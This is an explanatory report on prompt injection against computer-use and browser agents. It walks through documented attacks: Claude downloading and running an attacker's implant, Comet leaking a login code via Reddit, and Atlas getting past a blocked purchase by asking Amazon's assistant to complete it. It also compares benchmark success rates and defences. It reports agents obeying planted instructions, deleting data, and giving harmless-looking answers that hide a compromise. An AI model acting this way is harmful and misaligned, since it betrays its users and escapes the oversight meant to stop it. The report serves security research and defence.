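Anyone who can edit a shared document can put instructions in it for an agent to read. This includes an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account. An attacker can also write an entire document and share it with the victim.

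An attacker can put instructions in a file that the user downloads. Two days after Claude's computer use launched, Martin (2024) tested this in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* with a PDF that supposedly contained setup instructions. The user asked Claude to open the file and carry them out. Claude refused when the PDF contained a plain command to delete the system's files, but obeyed after Martin encoded the command and added a claim that the machine was a test environment. Martin's employer, HiddenLayer, sells software that detects such attacks.

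The taxonomy's testers also found that instructions in local files persuaded Claude easily. They guessed that it was more careful with web pages because attacks usually come from there, but they didn't test that explanation.

### Instructions that agents are built to trust

Programming agents such as Claude Code load instruction files from a project's folder. Developers use these files to tell the agent how to build and test the project, and the agent is supposed to follow them. An attacker who can change the project, or who publishes one for others to copy, can therefore put their own instructions in these files. Telling the agent to ignore instructions in outside content is little help, because the agent treats the files as part of its own instructions.

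*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes a similar problem with tools supplied by other companies. The model reads a description of each tool to learn how to use it, and a malicious supplier can hide instructions in that description. The survey also covers agents that keep notes between sessions. A document the agent finds during a web search can corrupt those notes and influence an unrelated task weeks later.

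The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik describes a link whose web address contains an attacker's request. When the user opens the link, the browser's agent treats the request as the user's own. The attack needs only that one click, and the model has no label showing that someone else wrote the text.

### The threat analysis of July 2025

A team at Microsoft looked beyond planted text in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, testing mainly OpenAI's Operator. The paper names seven classes of risk:

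- interfaces that mislead the agent about what it is clicking
- harmless-looking steps that together run an attacker's code
- exposure of the model's written reasoning
- ways around the requests for a user's approval
- indirect prompt injection
- confusion over whether the user or the agent took an action, and agents that exceed their task
- harmful content, such as false claims that the agent repeats or private details that it enters in a form

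These classes overlap, and one attack can involve several of them. The first of three exploits the team examined in detail began with a forum post that posed as a helpful tip and referred to a screenshot. Operator followed a link in the post, installed a browser-based text editor, and used it to create settings files that changed how the system opened spreadsheets. When Operator later opened an ordinary spreadsheet, the system ran the attacker's command. The command ran inside the isolated container that OpenAI provided, so the test did not compromise a user's own computer.

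For the second exploit, the researchers changed the logging function so that it saved the agent's reasoning to a desktop file whose name suggested that only administrators could read it. The agent wrote down plans that did not appear in its summary for the user. A remote attacker could not have changed that function, so the experiment is more relevant to careless system design than to attacks by outsiders.

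The third exploit misled Operator about a button. OpenAI introduced mitigations after Microsoft reported its findings. The Microsoft team found the same kinds of weakness in other agents but kept the details confidential. It gave no success rates for its three main exploits.

### Attacks on what the agent clicks

In that third test, the user asked Operator to enter a blog and summarise the latest post. The page had a button labeled "Enter the blog", which lay over a hidden part of another site where the user was logged in. Operator clicked the button and triggered a simulated payment. This trick, called clickjacking, is older than AI agents and also works on people. Many websites now prevent it by forbidding other sites to embed their pages.

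Clickjacking differs from prompt injection because the attacker gives the model no new instruction. Operator chose the correct button for its task, so training it to ignore strangers' instructions would not have helped. Clickjacking makes computer-use agents more dangerous, but it is not evidence that prompt injection will spread through them. A fake security warning can combine the two attacks if its text persuades the agent to click a button that does something other than what its label suggests.

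An agent is also vulnerable because the screen may change while it is thinking. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average delay of 6.5 seconds between screenshot and action in ten tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, a concealed window appeared over a "Place Order" button during this delay and caught Claude's click in all 45 trials. It caught none of the clicks from another model, Qwen3.6-plus, which aimed slightly lower. A transparent layer over the whole web page caught both models' clicks every time without changing the screenshot.

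In Xu's attacks, the attacker must already control a program on the user's desktop or a browser extension. Someone with that much access often has simpler ways to do harm, so these attacks are a smaller concern than malicious web pages.

A button can also secretly copy an attacker's text to the clipboard. Fortune (2025) reported that a user had demonstrated this attack on ChatGPT Atlas. After the agent clicks such a button, the next paste may insert the attacker's text.

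### A hotel booking, text by text

Suppose a user asks a desktop agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for two nights and to save the receipt in a travel folder. The agent uses the user's own browser and email account. A typical run would involve the following text:

| Step | Text the agent reads | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Built-in instructions and tool descriptions | The developer and the suppliers of any added tools |
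| Start | The request | The user |
| Search | Titles and extracts in the search results | The websites listed and the search engine |
| Search | Sponsored results | Advertisers |
| Choose a hotel | Menus, prices and buttons | The booking site |
| Choose a hotel | Descriptions and photographs | The hotels |
| Choose a hotel | Reviews | Past guests, and anyone who manages to post as one |
| Choose a hotel | Advertisements and pop-ups | Advertisers and the booking site |
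| Choose a hotel | Hidden page code, if the agent receives it | The booking site and the companies whose scripts it loads |
| Pay | The payment form and cancellation terms | The booking site, the payment company and the hotel |
| Find the receipt | Names of senders and subject lines in the inbox | Anyone who knows the user's address |
| Find the receipt | The confirmation email | The booking site, sometimes with a message from the hotel |
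| Save the receipt | The receipt itself | The booking site or the hotel |
| Save the receipt | Names of files already on the computer | The user and the sites that supplied the files |
| At any point | Notifications on the desktop | Installed programs and people who send the user messages |

Of everything the agent reads, only the request comes entirely from the user. A user may trust a booking site without knowing who wrote the reviews on it. In a test reported in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, a commenter on a fake travel site used the name "Booking" and told readers to book a cabin through a link. The link led to a malicious site that requested personal data. The agent trusted the comment, followed the link and prepared to act without triggering a safety check.

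A dishonest hotel has more places to put instructions than a reviewer does, because it may write the description, the message in the confirmation email and the receipt. If the agent misses an instruction in one of these, it may obey the same instruction in the next.

To find the confirmation in the inbox, the agent has to read the subject lines of other emails, which may come from people with no connection to the booking. An attacker could send a fake receipt to thousands of addresses, hoping that some of the recipients have just booked a hotel.

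## How an injected instruction turns into harm

An injected instruction can do harm in two ways. The agent may download and run an attacker's program, which gives the attacker control of the machine. The agent may instead misuse the accounts the user is logged in to, which requires no malicious program. Within days of the release of Claude's computer use, researchers showed that an attacker could take over the machine. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that most of the main browser agents could be made to misuse accounts.

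### From a web page to control of the machine

Before his October 2024 demonstration, Rehberger set up a command-and-control server with Sliver, a tool for security testers. He created a program that would connect the victim's computer to this server and put it on a web server. He then wrote a page meant to make Claude fetch the program.

His first versions of the page tried to get Claude to download the program from the command line. According to Embrace The Red, text on the page made Claude run a bash command on the first try, but Claude would not download the program this way. It objected to the untrusted address and to the use of wget, a common download command.

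Rehberger then tried the sort of trick that criminals use on people. The new page contained one sentence, addressed to the computer, with a link labeled "Support Tool" and a plain request to download the file and launch it. Claude did the following:

1. It clicked the link in Firefox, which downloaded the program.
2. It could not find the file in the download folder, so it ran a command to search for it.
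3. It changed the file's permissions to make it executable, because Linux does not normally run a downloaded file until someone does this.
4. It started the program, which connected to Rehberger's server.

From the server, Rehberger opened a command line on Claude's machine and found his program in the download folder. He calls a computer compromised this way a "ZombAI", after the "zombies" in a network of hijacked machines.

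Claude worked out how to find the file and change its permissions without directions from the page, as it would have for a user who wanted to install something. As agents become more capable, attackers can therefore give them less detailed instructions.

Claude had refused one way of fetching an unknown program but accepted another with the same result. It used the command line to find, prepare and start the program, so it wasn't avoiding the command line altogether. Its caution seems to have depended on what the request looked like. A command that downloads a file from an unfamiliar address looks more like an attack than a link to a support tool, which looks like routine maintenance. However, Rehberger changed the download method and the wording together, so it's unclear from his test which of them mattered. The difference could also be due to chance, since he saw only a few refusals and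 one success, and a model can respond differently to the same text on another run.

Rehberger later included the case in an academic paper, *Trust No AI* (2024), which advises developers not to let agents carry out sensitive operations automatically. He calls the pattern the "AI Kill Chain". Willison (2025) summarises it in *The Summer of Johann* as a prompt injection that turns the model into a confused deputy, which then uses its tools without anyone's approval. Asking the user for confirmation could stop the attack before the last step, if the user understood what the program was.

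### Caution that depends on presentation

In HiddenLayer's test the same week, Claude also refused at first to run the destructive command in the PDF. Martin said the refusal depended on Claude recognising the command as dangerous and treating that danger as a reason not to run it. He encoded the command to hide what it would do, but Claude still resisted running something it could not read. He overcame that resistance by claiming that the machine was a test environment where dangerous commands were acceptable.

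That claim was close to the truth, since Claude was running in a container that Martin could easily replace. But Claude's only evidence for it was the PDF, and an attacker could have written the same sentence about an office computer. The attack was sabotage, because it would have destroyed the user's files without giving the attacker any data or control.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, repeatedly tested Claude's computer use. They invented an AI refrigerator, built a website for it and advertised it on Reddit. They chose an obscure product so that real shoppers would be unlikely to find the posts. They gave Claude a credit card number and an address, and the website had a form that asked for card details.

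When Claude reached the website through a Reddit post, it entered the private data in 10 of 10 trials. When the researchers gave it the website's address directly, it did so in none of 10. A difference that large can't plausibly be chance. Li and colleagues concluded that the agent trusted the website because a well-known platform had led it there. But the Reddit post also contained an instruction to complete the user's request on the linked site, which Claude did not see when given the address directly. That instruction may explain the difference, alone or together with Reddit's reputation.

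The simplest posts, which had no images and gave hardly any reason to visit the website, worked best. A model that refused an obviously destructive command in October 2024 could still give away a card number after reading a few lines of ordinary text.

### The same attack on OpenHands

Rehberger reused the web page from his attack on Claude against OpenHands, an agent made mainly for programming, and changed only the program that the link delivered. In Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, the user asked the agent only to load the website. OpenHands downloaded the program and ran it, and the machine connected to Rehberger's server.

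The OpenHands user had asked only to see a page, so this result avoids one possible objection to Martin's test, in which the user had asked Claude to follow the instructions in the PDF. However, OpenHands can run on models from several companies, so the result does not show that the page would deceive every model.

Rehberger reported the flaw to All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, on 13 March 2025. The company acknowledged it on 30 March but did not answer his June inquiry, and he published the attack on 10 August. That month he published a report a day on flaws in AI tools, and Willison found that an "alarming number" of companies had let 90 or 120 days pass without a fix. Willison suspected that fixing many of these flaws would have made the tools much less useful.

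Most of the tools in that series were programming agents. An agent needs a command line to run an attacker's program the way Claude did, but it does not need to see a screen or use a mouse. The ZombAIs attack is therefore not limited to computer-use agents.

### Harm through logged-in accounts

A browser agent can harm its user without running any code. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each later request so that the site treats the request as the user's own. According to Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), browsers with built-in agents reuse these cookies for the agent's requests. An attacker who can instruct the agent can therefore use the account without knowing the password.

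Trail of Bits compares this to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Developers spent years building defences against it. The malicious page in that attack usually can't read the other site's reply, but an agent can read it and pass it on.

The malicious page can't read the reply because of the same-origin policy, the main rule browsers use to keep websites apart. An origin is roughly a website's address, and code from one origin can't read or change a page from another. If a user has a bank's website open in one tab and an attacker's in the next, the attacker's code can't see the bank balance.

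But the same-origin policy restricts only the code on web pages. A user can still read the balance in one tab and type it into a form in the other, and a browser agent can do the same on an attacker's orders. The browser doesn't block this because no code from the attacker's site reads the bank's page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, conclude that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

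### Brave's attack on Comet

Brave's August 2025 disclosure showed this on a commercial product, Comet. Chaikin and Sahib placed instructions in a Reddit comment, behind a spoiler tag that hides text until a reader clicks it. The user opened the thread in Comet and clicked the summary button. Comet sent part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the assistant followed the instructions in the comment.

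The assistant first opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the user's email address. It then started a new login with that email address, using a variant of Perplexity's web address that browsers treat as a different site, because the user was already logged in at the normal one. Perplexity sent a one-time code to the user's mailbox. The assistant read the code in Gmail, where the user was also logged in, and posted the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment. The attacker could use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

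The user did nothing after clicking the summary button. The one-time code gave no protection because it only proves that the person logging in can read the user's email, which the assistant could also do. The attacker did not need a server to receive the data, since anyone could read the reply on Reddit.

Perplexity received the report on 25 July 2025 and introduced a fix two days later, but Brave found the fix incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the problem was solved, and Brave published the details a week later. Brave then found that Perplexity still had not fully blocked this kind of attack.

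### Other ways through the user's accounts

An agent may not recognise that it is opening a private account. In its pre-launch audit of Comet, Trail of Bits wrote pages telling the agent that the article was split into several parts, all of which it had to collect before writing a summary. The link to one part pointed to the attacker's site, which redirected the browser to the user's Gmail. The agent copied the emails as if they were part of the article and sent them to the attacker in a URL.

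Rehberger found a comparable gap in OpenAI's Operator. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* explains that the agent often asked the user for confirmation before submitting a form, but hardly ever before typing. Rehberger built a page that sent text to his server as someone typed it. Instructions in a GitHub issue, a public report of a software problem, led Operator to copy a private email address from the user's settings on the forum Hacker News and paste it into that page. The same method obtained a home address and phone number from Booking.com.

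Some attacks stay within a single website. In one case, Trail of Bits sent an Instagram user a direct message containing instructions. When the user asked for a summary, the agent collected names of contacts or extracts from other messages, which it could send to the attacker through the Instagram chat. This theft would work even if browsers applied the same-origin policy to agents, because the data would never leave the site.

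Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with AI assistants in early 2026. ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode carried data between sites, in both directions between an embedded page and the page around it. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the access needed for such a theft, but refused the simple instructions in the test. Brave's, Microsoft's and Mozilla's assistants gave attackers fewer opportunities, mainly because they could do less on a page. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. Roesner and Kohlbrenner were asking what protects the user if an injection succeeds. OpenAI's objection would be fair if they had been asking whether Atlas resists injections.

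Zenity, a security company, attacked agents in five companies' browsers and extensions and presented the results at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. In a test described in Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, a user asked OpenAI's Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden text on the sign-up page made Atlas send a message to all the user's WhatsApp contacts, inviting them to sign up too. In another test, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, but Atlas then asked Amazon's shopping assistant to complete it, and the assistant did.

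### The two routes compared

| | The agent runs the attacker's program | The agent acts in the user's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Control of the machine and the data on it, until someone removes the program | Much of what the user can do in those accounts, such as reading email, sending messages or buying goods |
| Access the agent must hold | A way to start programs, usually a command line, and a network connection | A browser in which the user is logged in |
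| What the user might notice | A download and a few commands on the agent's screen, then very little | Pages opening during the task, and afterwards sent messages, orders or security codes in the inbox |

What an attacker gains from a compromised machine depends on what is on it. A malicious program in an empty container has little to steal, but on a developer's own computer it could read source code and passwords. It could also steal the browser's cookies and use them to get into the user's accounts.

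At Black Hat, a malicious calendar invitation in Perplexity's Comet browser let an attacker take over an entire PC in about five seconds, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*. The attack worked because Comet could read and write files on the computer, a flaw that Perplexity has since fixed.

Attacks through a person's accounts are more specific to computer control than malware is, because few programming agents have someone's email, shopping and social media accounts open at once. If computer control becomes a major route for prompt injection, the reason is more likely to be access to these accounts than malware.

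A user who watches the screen could catch either kind of attack, but one who reads only the agent's final answer may not. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack in which Comet gave the user a harmless answer after the attacker had compromised the user's account with 1Password, a password manager. In later red-teaming, such concealment is a goal in its own right. Brave's attack left more evidence, because the code remained in the user's inbox and the stolen data was in a public Reddit reply.

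### What a demonstration proves

A successful demonstration proves that an attack is possible and refutes any claim that the product is immune, but it does not show how often the attack would succeed. One exploit that Trail of Bits wrote for Comet worked with accidental spelling mistakes in its fake system warning. When the testers corrected the mistakes, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Testing only the corrected version would have suggested that Comet was safe from the attack.

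Results may also be hard to repeat. On his first try, Rehberger made Operator change the user's GitHub status without asking for confirmation, but he never managed it again. According to Embrace The Red, his thefts of profile data worked "quite reliably" until about two weeks after he reported them to OpenAI. He did not know what OpenAI had changed.

Demonstrations are even weaker evidence of how often users will encounter an attack, because the researcher leads the agent to it. Rehberger pasted the address of his GitHub issue into Operator and told OpenHands to load his page. Li and colleagues recorded ten thefts in ten trials, but they measured only what happened after Claude had reached the malicious post. In everyday use, an agent might never open that post.

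Demonstrations are also a poor basis for ranking products, because researchers may try harder or have better luck with one than with another. SC Media reported from Zenity's talk that Chrome with Gemini was the only browser that "came out looking good", but Gulf News, writing about the same research, reported that Atlas had the strongest protections.

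## What the first controlled tests found, 2024 to 2025

Between November 2024 and June 2025, five research teams measured how often prompt injection works against computer-use agents by repeating attacks across many tasks and several models. OpenAI also published figures for Operator when it launched the product in January 2025. The reported success rates range from 0% to 100%, largely because the teams measured different things under different conditions. They tested models that their developers have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

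### How the tests were built

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) drew pop-ups onto the agent's screen while it worked. They used 50 easy tasks from OSWorld and 72 from VisualWebArena, a benchmark made of copied websites. Each pop-up contained a short version of the user's request, which a real attacker would rarely know, along with an instruction to click at a particular point and a button labeled "OK". The researchers added a pop-up at every step where the screen had room for one. Clicking a pop-up did nothing, and the task continued.

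The attacker in *VPI-Bench* doesn't know the user's request, but the attacks require much more than a click. For an attack to succeed, the agent may have to find a file with bank details and upload it, or delete files from the computer. About 72% of the 306 cases need access to the machine outside the browser.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker less power. The team, from Meta, argued that someone who controls a shop's payment page can steal card numbers without an agent's help. Their attacker could therefore only write posts, comments and issue reports on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The 21 attacker goals included deleting the user's project, making the attacker an owner of it and changing the email address on the user's account. The team combined each goal with two simple user requests and two styles of injection,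 which made 84 tests.

In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) applied a similar limit but made the user's computer the target. They connected a virtual Ubuntu machine to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. The user asked the agent to install software, change a setting or set up a project using advice from one of these sites. The attacker's text claimed that the agent first had to do something else, such as delete a system folder or send out a private file. Combining nine user tasks, 24 attacker goals and four variations in wording produced 864 cases.

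*OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) has 150 tasks built on OSWorld, only some of which involve prompt injection. The others test whether agents help users who want to do harm, and whether agents cause harm without anyone prompting them to.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which describes how the company tested the model, reports a test with 31 injection scenarios, all of which had worked on earlier versions.

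| Test | Setting | Agents | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, November 2024 | Pop-ups on a virtual desktop and copied websites, 122 tasks | Five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | The agent clicked the pop-up, counted for each step | 62 to 100%, average 86% |
| OpenAI, January 2025 | 31 scenarios that had worked on earlier versions | Operator | The model gave in, according to an automatic check | 23%, or 62% without safeguards |
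| Evtimov and colleagues, April 2025 | Posts and comments on copies of Reddit and GitLab, 84 tests | Web agents using OpenAI models, and Claude on a desktop | The agent started the attacker's task | 17 to 86% |
| Same tests | Same | Same | The agent completed the attacker's task | 0 to 17% |
| Liao and colleagues, May 2025 | Virtual Ubuntu machine with a forum, chat and file sharing, 864 cases | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Operator | The agent completed the attacker's task in at least one of three runs | 8 to 66% |
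| *VPI-Bench*, June 2025 | Copies of five platforms, 306 cases | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on a desktop | The agent completed the attacker's task | 0 to 51%, depending on the platform |
| Same benchmark, other cases | Same five platforms | Several models in a browser | Same | 17 to 100%, depending on the platform |
| *OS-Harm*, June 2025 | Virtual desktop, 150 tasks in all | Models including o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | The agent complied with a basic injection | 20% |

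The 20% figure for *OS-Harm* is the least certain in the table because it comes from a third-party summary of the paper and has no breakdown by model.

### Clicking, starting and finishing

The two 86% figures in the table measure different things. Zhang and colleagues' figure is the average share of steps in which an agent clicked a pop-up. Evtimov and colleagues' figure is the share of tests in which one model, OpenAI's o1, started on the attacker's task.

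Zhang and colleagues tested only whether the agent could be led to click, although a click can do serious harm if it starts a download. Agents clicked on pop-ups without any text in fewer than 4% of steps, which showed that they were responding to the wording and not clicking on whatever covered the screen. The attack also wasted the agents' time, which reduced the share of user tasks they completed by 47%.

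Evtimov and colleagues measured both how often the attacker diverted the agent from the user's task and how often the agent completed the attacker's task. A language model judged the first from a record of the agent's thoughts and actions. A separate program judged the second by checking whether the project was gone or the email address had changed. With o1, the agent was diverted in 72 of the 84 tests and completed the attacker's task in 14. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was diverted in 45 and completed the task in 3. The attack's success rate against o1 could therefore be reported as 86% or 17%, depending on the measure.

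Using a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded introduces some error. *VPI-Bench* takes a majority vote of three models, which matched human judgements of completed attacks 95% of the time. Liao and colleagues criticise *OS-Harm* because an injection might mislead its judge as well as the agent. They used programs that inspect the machine to decide whether an attack had succeeded, and used a language model only to count attempts.

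### Protection through incapacity

Many attacks failed after the agent had begun to follow the injected instructions, which Evtimov and colleagues called "security through incompetence". They followed GPT-4o through each of the 21 attacker goals for one user request. In nearly half of the cases, its first action after reading the injection served the attacker. Sometimes it later returned to the user's task, but it often clicked on something irrelevant, even while its written reasoning still described the attacker's goal.

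The effect is easier to see when the success rate is split in two:

attacks completed = attacks started × share of started attacks that the agent can finish

The attack success rate is the share of attacks the model starts to carry out multiplied by the share of those it finishes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in these tests, that is about 54% × 7%, or 4%. For o1 it is about 86% × 19%, or 17%. Training a model to resist injections lowers the share it starts, but general progress in operating computers raises the share it can finish. If Claude had started as many attacks but finished 80% of them, its success rate would have been 43%.

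Results from Liao and colleagues fit this explanation. In the versions built for computer use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted fewer attacks than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (64% of cases compared with 74%), but completed more (43% compared with 31%).

They also ran 50 cases from start to finish, so the agent had to find the poisoned page by itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the attack in 25. In 15 of the others it never reached the right page, and in 7 it tried to carry out the attack but failed. It ignored the injection in only 3 cases and never identified one as an attack. So 22 of the 25 unsuccessful attacks failed because the agent was poor at navigating or carrying out tasks, and its developers were working to improve both skills.

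The agents' limited abilities did little to prevent simple sabotage. Deleting a folder takes one command, and GPT-4o completed between 90 and 95% of the attacks that altered or destroyed data. Stealing a file takes longer, because the agent has to open it, copy the contents and send them somewhere. None of the agents managed this through the forum or the file-sharing site, although GPT-4o tried in 88% of the forum cases. Theft through the chat service succeeded in up to 33% of cases, probably because sending a message is easier than uploading a file.

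These results don't show that every more capable agent will be less safe. Attacks in this study succeeded most often against GPT-4o and least often against Operator, which OpenAI had trained specifically to use a computer. The comparison between Claude and o1 in *WASP* is uneven. Claude had to operate a whole desktop from screenshots, open a browser and log in, while the o1 agent was already logged in, read the page as text and had ready-made browser commands. These software differences could explain much of the gap in how many attacks they finished.

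The observation shows that a low rate of completed attacks can be temporary. To find out whether a model resists injections, a developer needs to look at how often it starts to obey them. If it often does, the agent may become dangerous the next time it gets better at using a computer. This happened at least once on the 50 start-to-finish cases, where attacks on the later Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 83% of the time.

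### What the attacker knew, and how many chances it had

The pop-ups in the study by Zhang and colleagues worked partly because they repeated the user's request. When the researchers had a language model guess the request from the screen instead, GPT-4 Turbo's click rate on the desktop fell from 93% to 54%. The rate was still 90% with a fake virus warning, which requires no knowledge of the user. On the copied websites, GPT-4o clicked in 62% of steps when the pop-up repeated the request, but in only 8% when the text was a guess and 1% when it was a virus warning. The average of 86% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an attacker who doesn't know the user's request could succeed on an ordinary website.

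Evtimov and colleagues found a smaller drop. Their standard injections also mentioned the user's task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started to carry out 50% of these attacks and 32% of the generic versions, none of which it completed.

An attacker can often guess what a user will request without knowing the user. Anyone who opens a forum thread about installing a program probably wants to install it. Liao and colleagues assumed this when they built their cases, and tested only requests that matched the page's topic. Their rates apply to users who arrive with the expected request, and would be lower for random visitors.

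The user's request also affects how often an agent attempts an attack. In the email cases of *VPI-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 97% of the attacks when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but only 17% when the user wanted a summary. An injected request to send something apparently stands out less when the task already involves sending messages. Asking an agent only to read is safer than asking it to respond, though Brave's attack on Comet began with a request for a summary.

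Repeating the attack raised some of the success rates. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, an agent that ignored one pop-up saw another at the next step, while most of the other tests contained a single injection. In one experiment, the researchers warned GPT-4 Turbo about pop-ups at every step and then reworded the attack to get around the warning. The agent clicked in 10% of steps but at least once in 44% of tasks, which is the more relevant rate for an attack that needs only one click.

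Liao and colleagues ran each case three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. By that count, 43% of attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded. The success rate for a single run must therefore lie between 14%, if every successful attack worked exactly once, and 43%, if each worked all three times.

In most of their cases, Liao and colleagues also placed the agent directly on the poisoned page, because GPT-4o often failed to reach it. In the 50 cases run from start to finish, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 100% when it started on the poisoned page. Both rates are higher than they would be for typical cases, because the researchers had chosen the 50 cases in which attacks had worked best.

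### Browser agents and desktop agents

The widest gap between browser and desktop agents appears in *VPI-Bench*. On a copy of Amazon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 32% of the attacks when it controlled a desktop and 100% when it used Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a browser. On a copy of BBC News, the rates were 17% and 97%. The other models tested in a browser also completed most attacks on the shopping, travel and news sites. GPT-5, added in a revised version of the study, did no better.

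Desktop agents are not necessarily safer than browser agents. Claude's desktop setup included a protective layer from Anthropic that Browser Use lacked. The attacks also differed, with those on the desktop agent involving files and commands on the machine and those on the browser agent involving a real Google Drive account that the researchers had created for the test. On the chat platform the order was reversed, with rates of 46% for the desktop agent and 17% for the browser agent. With email, the rates were almost the same.

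The desktop results also varied by platform. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed none of the attacks on the news site and recognised about two-thirds of them. It completed 45% of those in emails and 51% of those in chat messages. The study suggests that a pop-up asking for access to local files looks out of place when the user only wants a summary of the news, while a request in an email looks normal. Liao and colleagues also found that chat messages were the most effective channel, and suspected that agents trust a direct message more than a public comment. This is troubling for the prediction about computer control, because attackers can use email and chat to reach a chosen person.

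A test on copied websites can only measure harm that happens on those sites. In *WASP*, an attacker could take over an account or a project, but no test affected the user's own computer. A full operating system allows more serious attacks, such as deleting system files, but also gives an agent more opportunities to fail. A lower attack success rate on a desktop may therefore represent greater harm than a higher rate in a browser.

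### Warnings, training and checks

Several teams tried to protect the agents by adding a warning to their instructions. Zhang and colleagues told the models to ignore pop-ups, which had almost no effect. A more specific warning not to follow on-screen instructions to click reduced GPT-4 Turbo's click rate on the desktop from 93% to 52%, but could also make an agent ignore a legitimate instruction. In *WASP*, a warning roughly halved the share of attacks that GPT-4o began to follow, from 32% to 17% when it read pages as text, but hardly affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The warning in *VPI-Bench* lowered the rates for some combinations of model and platform and raised them for others.

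Training against injections did not guarantee better results either. OpenAI had trained o1 and GPT-4o mini to give instructions from the developer and user priority over text returned by a tool. Evtimov and colleagues set up their agents so that web pages arrived only as tool results, where this training should have helped most. But o1 began carrying out 86% of the attacks, more than any other model in the study. The share fell to 58% when the researchers moved the agent's basic instructions to a different type of message, so the training had evidently not taught the model to prioritize instructions consistently.

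OpenAI reported more progress with Operator. In the 31 scenarios, the model's rate of obeying injections was 62% without safeguards, 47% with written warnings alone and 23% for the final model. Because an earlier version had failed every scenario, the 62% probably overstates how often the unprotected model would obey a random injection. The 23% could understate the danger from new attacks, since the developers already knew about these. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

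In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) moved Operator from a model based on GPT-4o to one based on its newer o3. OpenAI then repeated the test and reported 20%, down from 23%. If the scenarios were the same 31, the difference is about one scenario and could be due to chance.

Operator also had a monitor, a separate model that paused the agent when it suspected an injection on the screen. According to OpenAI, the monitor caught 76 of 77 red-teaming attempts and raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. OpenAI raised its detection rate from 79% to 99% within a day, but only after testers had found new attacks in one session.

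Liao and colleagues tested Operator independently. Their attacks succeeded 8% of the time with its safety checks and 31% without them. The lower figure assumes that the user sees each warning and stops the attack, while the higher one assumes that the user approves everything, as people often do when a dialog box interrupts them. Operator was the safest agent in the study, but much of that safety depended on the user paying attention. In the 50 start-to-finish cases, the monitor's warnings stopped 30 attacks and requests for permission stopped another 3.

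### What the tests established about the prediction

By the summer of 2025, these tests had established one premise of the argument, that models sometimes follow instructions in what they read. Researchers at several institutions had found this behavior in models from every major American developer, mostly using short texts that people had written by hand. OpenAI's own figures also showed it. There was no longer a good reason to dismiss the success of Rehberger's web page as luck with one product.

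The tests gave less clear evidence of how much harm would follow. In April, Evtimov and colleagues concluded that agents were not yet capable of completing most attacks and that researchers should demonstrate stronger attacks. A month later, Liao and colleagues reported that agents completed attacks on a virtual machine in up to two-thirds of cases. Their result is stronger evidence of danger to a user's computer because they used programs to confirm the damage. But it depended on conditions that favoured the attacker, including a request that matched the planted text and three attempts at each case.

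Every team put a poisoned page in the task, so none of them measured how often a user would encounter one in ordinary browsing. The tests also did not compare computer-use agents with programming agents or email assistants under the same conditions. They could not show whether screen control would account for a large or small share of prompt injection. The results did give attackers a reason to try prompt injection, because an agent that obeyed a crude message in a laboratory would probably obey a similar one on a public forum.

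## How later models fare against attackers who adapt

Anthropic published the results of its own attacks on Claude for Chrome in August 2025, when it began a trial of the extension with 1,000 subscribers. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new protections and 11.2% of the time with them. In one successful attack, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for the mailbox to be cleared out for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking first.

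The testers ran Claude in its autonomous mode, in which it asks for permission less often. If it had asked more often, an attentive user might have stopped some of the successful attacks. Anthropic also tested four kinds of attack that only work in a browser, such as instructions in hidden form fields, and its protections reduced their success rate from 35.7% to 0%. But Anthropic had built those protections with these attacks in mind and did not publish the number of cases, so the 0% is weak evidence about attacks it had not thought of.

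Criminals can also change their methods once a defence stops them. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises based on how the target model or its defence responds. Since late 2025, developers and outside researchers have used such attacks more often in their tests, along with much larger collections of attacks.

### The same model against stronger attacks

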